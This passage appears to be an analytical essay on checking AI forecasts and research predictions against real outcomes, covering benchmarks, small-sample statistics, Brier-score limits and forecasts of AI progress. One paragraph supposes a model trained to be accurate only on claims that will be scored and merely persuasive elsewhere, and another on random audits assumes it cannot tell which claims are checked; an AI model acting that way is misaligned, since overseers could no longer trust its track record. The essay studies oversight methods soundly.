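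The models' inputs included the authors' names, so their predictions could have relied on the authors' fame. A baseline using only the authors' earlier citation counts would show how much of the models' accuracy fame could explain.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment's result is a better outcome to score against, because it doesn't depend on a paper's popularity. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model can predict which of two ideas for solving the same problem did better on a set of benchmarks. The test had 1,585 pairs of ideas, all published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. On ideas about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training and a tool for finding papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time, far more often than human experts did.

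*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on similar pairs, so that researchers can discard weak ideas before testing them. A laboratory that discarded ideas this way would never learn how they would have performed.

The best-known test of this kind is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They showed 15 language models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, each made up of one from a 2023 journal article and a copy with the result changed. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Experts who rated their own knowledge of the subject highest reached only 66.2%.

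These results were already published, so Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised them. They found none, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones. But the scientists who wrote each abstract already knew the result, and their choice of background can hint at it, much as the wording of a question based on a news report can hint at the answer. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models combine the result with the background and methods, but we would expect the drop just as much if the background gave the result away.

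Experiments that nobody has published avoid this problem. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 16 tasks built from unpublished laboratory work on antibodies, chemical reactions and battery liquids. The laboratories had already measured the results, but no model could have found them online or in its training text. A model receives the materials and the procedure, then has eight hours and web access to rank the candidates by the result it expects. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The researchers tested twelve models, one of them at two levels of effort, which made thirteen setups. Twelve of the thirteen did significantly better than chance. Among the eleven that completed at least nine tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

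Another 100 tasks came from recent papers. On these, how evaluators scored refusals affected the results more than any difference in skill. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the tasks it answered, but it refused 56 of the 100 because of a filter for biological risks. When evaluators counted refusals as complete failures, it came second to last.

Experimental results also contain noise that no forecaster can predict. *TasteVal* (2026), which asks models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, estimates this noise by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random numbers. It measures a forecast's error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least about 0.21 on this scale, so a model with an error of 0.25 could improve only slightly.

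### What 21 companies can show

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, a system for ranking business plans. Language models extract facts from each plan, and a fixed program turns those facts into a score. The pilot used descriptions of companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. Of the 21 companies with a clear outcome, 6 succeeded and 15 did not. RouteCast's AUC was 0.756, with an uncertainty range of 0.471 to 0.980, so its ranking could be almost perfect or no better than guessing.

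Six successful and 15 unsuccessful companies make only 90 pairs, of which RouteCast ranked 68 correctly, for an AUC of 0.76. In the published scores, RouteCast placed one very successful local-delivery company above only three of the 15 unsuccessful ones. Without that company, the AUC would be 65/75, or 0.87.

The pilot can't rule out leakage either. Manchuliantsau removed the companies' names, but the list of cases marks six as still recognisable, and four of those were successes. A score that only ranked those six above the rest would have an AUC of 0.77, slightly better than RouteCast's.

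A language model that rated the same descriptions had an AUC of 0.678 without the companies' names and 0.761 with them. Manchuliantsau reasonably treats this as a warning about leakage, although the difference amounts to only about seven success-failure pairs. At the same success rate, a test with 100 successes would need 350 companies and would narrow the error range for the AUC to roughly 0.70 to 0.82. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, presents the pilot only as a check that the procedure works.

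### Using outcomes to test the overseer

When people or AI systems rate claims that nobody can check directly, later outcomes can show whether their ratings were any good.

Researchers more often compare one set of judges with another. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges' rankings of research proposals agreed less with a human panel's rankings than individual reviewers' rankings did. This doesn't show the AI judges were worse, because the panel may have been wrong. AI judges may also agree with one another because they share errors, as *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out. Tu and colleagues found this pattern, with the models' rankings having an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements.

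A direct test of the overseers could use forecasts like those in the technology protocol. Suppose a model makes 400 predictions and writes an argument for each, and half of them later come true. Before any outcome exists, one group of reviewers accepts or rejects each prediction without seeing the argument, and another group does so after reading it. Evaluators seal both sets of verdicts and wait. The results might look like this:

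| Reviewers see | True predictions accepted | False predictions accepted | Share of accepted predictions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 60% |
| The prediction and the argument | 170 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 53% |

The arguments persuaded reviewers to accept more true predictions, but also many more false ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates fell from 20 points to 10. An evaluator who looked only at the true predictions would wrongly conclude that the arguments helped. Even 400 predictions would leave some doubt about the fall, because its standard error would be about 6 points. About 1,600 independent predictions would halve the standard error.

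The reviewers' verdicts also need a baseline, which the model's own probabilities can provide. If those probabilities separate true from false predictions better than the verdicts do, the reviewers may be adding nothing. Cases where the two disagree are the most informative, because oversight is useful only if reviewers can catch the model's confident errors. In a stricter version of the test, the model has to argue for a randomly chosen side of each question. Once the outcomes are known, evaluators can measure how often a good argument for the wrong side persuaded the reviewers.

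The nearest published examples cover only part of this design. In BrainBench, evaluators could score the results that human experts picked, but no AI tried to persuade the experts. RouteCast's pilot compared an AI judge's ratings of companies with what later happened to them. However, the outcomes were years old and could have leaked to the judge, and the judge didn't rate another AI's arguments. Manchuliantsau also cites a tournament on Kickstarter crowdfunding projects that collected predictions before the outcomes were known, which prevents this leakage. Evaluators who don't want to wait years could begin with predictions that can be checked within months, although reviewers who do well on those may do worse on longer-term ones.

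### From claims that outcomes settle to claims they don't

Even if 90% of a model's settled claims turned out to be right, we can expect the same of claims that nobody can check only if the two groups are similar enough.

Two tasks may look more alike than they are. In one of the unpublished experiments, Tu and colleagues asked models to rank battery liquids by how well they conduct electricity. All thirteen setups scored between 0.89 and 0.95. The researchers then asked the models to rank eight similar liquids by the range of voltages they could withstand. The twelve setups that answered scored between −0.55 and 0.07, so none did noticeably better than chance and some tended to rank the liquids in reverse. Someone who had seen only the conductivity scores would have had good reason to trust the voltage rankings.

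Claims that get checked are also often easier to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that forecasting systems have long records on questions such as who will win an election, but much shorter ones on slow changes to a whole society or on events without precedent. Its author asked two commercial systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that these systems are not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad. The objection may well be right, but anyone could use it to dismiss an unwelcome forecast. It would be more convincing if people decided which questions the systems were not good at before seeing the answers.

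The model's incentives may also differ. Developers can reward accuracy when they have outcomes to score, but for other claims they may have only people's opinion of the answer. A system trained this way could be accurate on claims that will be scored and merely convincing on the rest. No matter how many settled claims evaluators collected, its track record would look the same as that of a system that is accurate on all claims.

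Random checks help when claims are expensive but not impossible to check. A company might let a model answer 10,000 questions, then pay for careful experiments on 200 chosen at random. If the model can't tell from a question whether it will be checked, its accuracy on those 200 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest. This method doesn't work for claims that can't be checked at all.

Evaluators can still test this kind of inference on claims they can check. They could use a model's accuracy in chemistry to predict its accuracy in biology, or its accuracy on easy questions to predict its accuracy on hard ones, and then compare their predictions with the results. If the predictions are often far off, evaluators have little reason to trust a similar inference about claims nobody can check. Accurate predictions would give some support for that inference, though it would remain untested.

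### What 300 successes leave open

A system that has never failed in testing can still have a failure rate that matters. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%, so 300 successes in a row are just compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a system that fails 1% of the time. The general result, called the rule of three, is that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

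A system that failed 1% of the time would give 10,000 wrong answers in a million uses. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Correlated trials provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 300 trials came in six groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much evidence as about 51 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 6%.

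### Rare disasters and extreme values

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of small probabilities. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. A forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. A forecast of 0.01% understates the danger a hundredfold, but its expected score is 0.0100. Evaluators would need a very large number of such forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart.

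Scores on yes-or-no questions can also fail to reflect how far wrong a forecast is. For example, two models might forecast an epidemic that has 1,000 new cases a week. Both give a 60% chance that there will be more than 2,000 a week in five months. Each also gives a 90th percentile, a number that it gives the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. The first model's is 5,000 and the second's is 500,000. If the epidemic fades to 800 cases a week, both models get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question. A standard penalty for a 90th percentile above the outcome is a tenth of the difference, which is 420 for the first model and 49,920 for the second.

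Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models make this kind of error more often. They asked models for five percentiles and used a score that amounts to adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold. They correlated accuracy with each model's general ability on other benchmarks, so a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

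| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv games, shortest horizon | 0.67 |
| Freeciv games, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then shrink | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with the same kind of drop | 0.61 |
| American measles outbreaks, 2 weeks ahead | 0.64 |
| American measles outbreaks, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| American house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
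| Recent American influenza seasons | 0.14 (could be chance) |

More capable models recognise exponential growth and extend it further, so their forecasts have larger errors when the growth stops. In one forecast of prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as something that could end the inflation but followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. When the models were told what the numbers represented, the more capable ones became more accurate than the others on covid-19 cases, but the information made no difference for hyperinflation.

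The effect seems limited to series whose accelerating growth may suddenly break, since it doesn't appear with steady growth or influenza. The researchers chose the house-price, covid and hyperinflation data because the trends had broken, and this selection would exaggerate how often a forecaster meets the problem. The measles data are more representative because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The paper dates from May 2026, so newer models may behave differently. On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45. A benchmark of only such questions would therefore rank the models with the worst forecasts of extreme values highest.

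### When an unlikely event happens

According to Alexander, leading forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The seven mathematical problems each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, on 8 September. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI.

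A single event can change how far to trust one forecaster over another. Suppose a rival had said 50%, and someone trusted the first group over the rival by 9 to 1. The event was ten times as likely according to the rival, so the odds become

9 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.9

or slightly less than even. If AI had solved no such problem, the odds would have risen to 9 × 0.95/0.50, or about 17 to 1. The size of the shift depends on how much the two disagreed. Against a rival who had said 7%, the proof would have changed 9 to 1 only to about 6 to 1.

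This calculation assumes that the question counted a proof as soon as it appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes an earlier survey that counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognised the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. Mainly because of that rule, the forecaster Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Alexander reports the 5% without the wording of the question. If the same rule applied, the 5% reflected the Clay Institute's procedures as much as the forecasters' opinion of AI, and the predicted event hasn't happened yet.

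People may also remember the 5% because it looks so wrong. It is fairer to score a list of forecasts fixed in advance. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews many forecasts from the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, was 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

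These errors aren't independent, because faster AI progress than expected would cause all of them. Multiplying the odds by a tenth for each would count the same surprise several times. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and the leaders of AI companies were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Still, superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, and it did not carry over to AI, where Todd finds that they underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

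### Claims that no outcome will settle

Some claims can never be checked against an outcome. A model might recommend that a city build a hospital instead of a school. Evaluators can later check the model's forecast of how many lives the hospital would save, but no record will show how to weigh those lives against the education that children missed. Evaluators can only separate the forecast from the value judgement, so that people don't treat a good score on the forecast as evidence that the value judgement is right.

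Evaluators can partly test a model's explanations. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a solar company will fail and explains that its panels wear out too quickly. The company may instead have failed because of its debts. The two explanations lead to different predictions about other companies. If the panels were at fault, well-financed firms that use the same materials should struggle too. Evaluators can seal and score those predictions, but they can't test which of two explanations is right if they differ only about what would have happened had the company made another choice.

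A correct answer also doesn't show that the model had a good reason for it. Ye and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the logs of 630 runs that ended in the right answer. It noted luck or guessing in 43% of them and unsupported claims in 27%. These figures are an AI's judgments and haven't been tested against any outcome. A long record of accurate forecasts makes luck a less likely explanation, but the model could still have used shortcuts.
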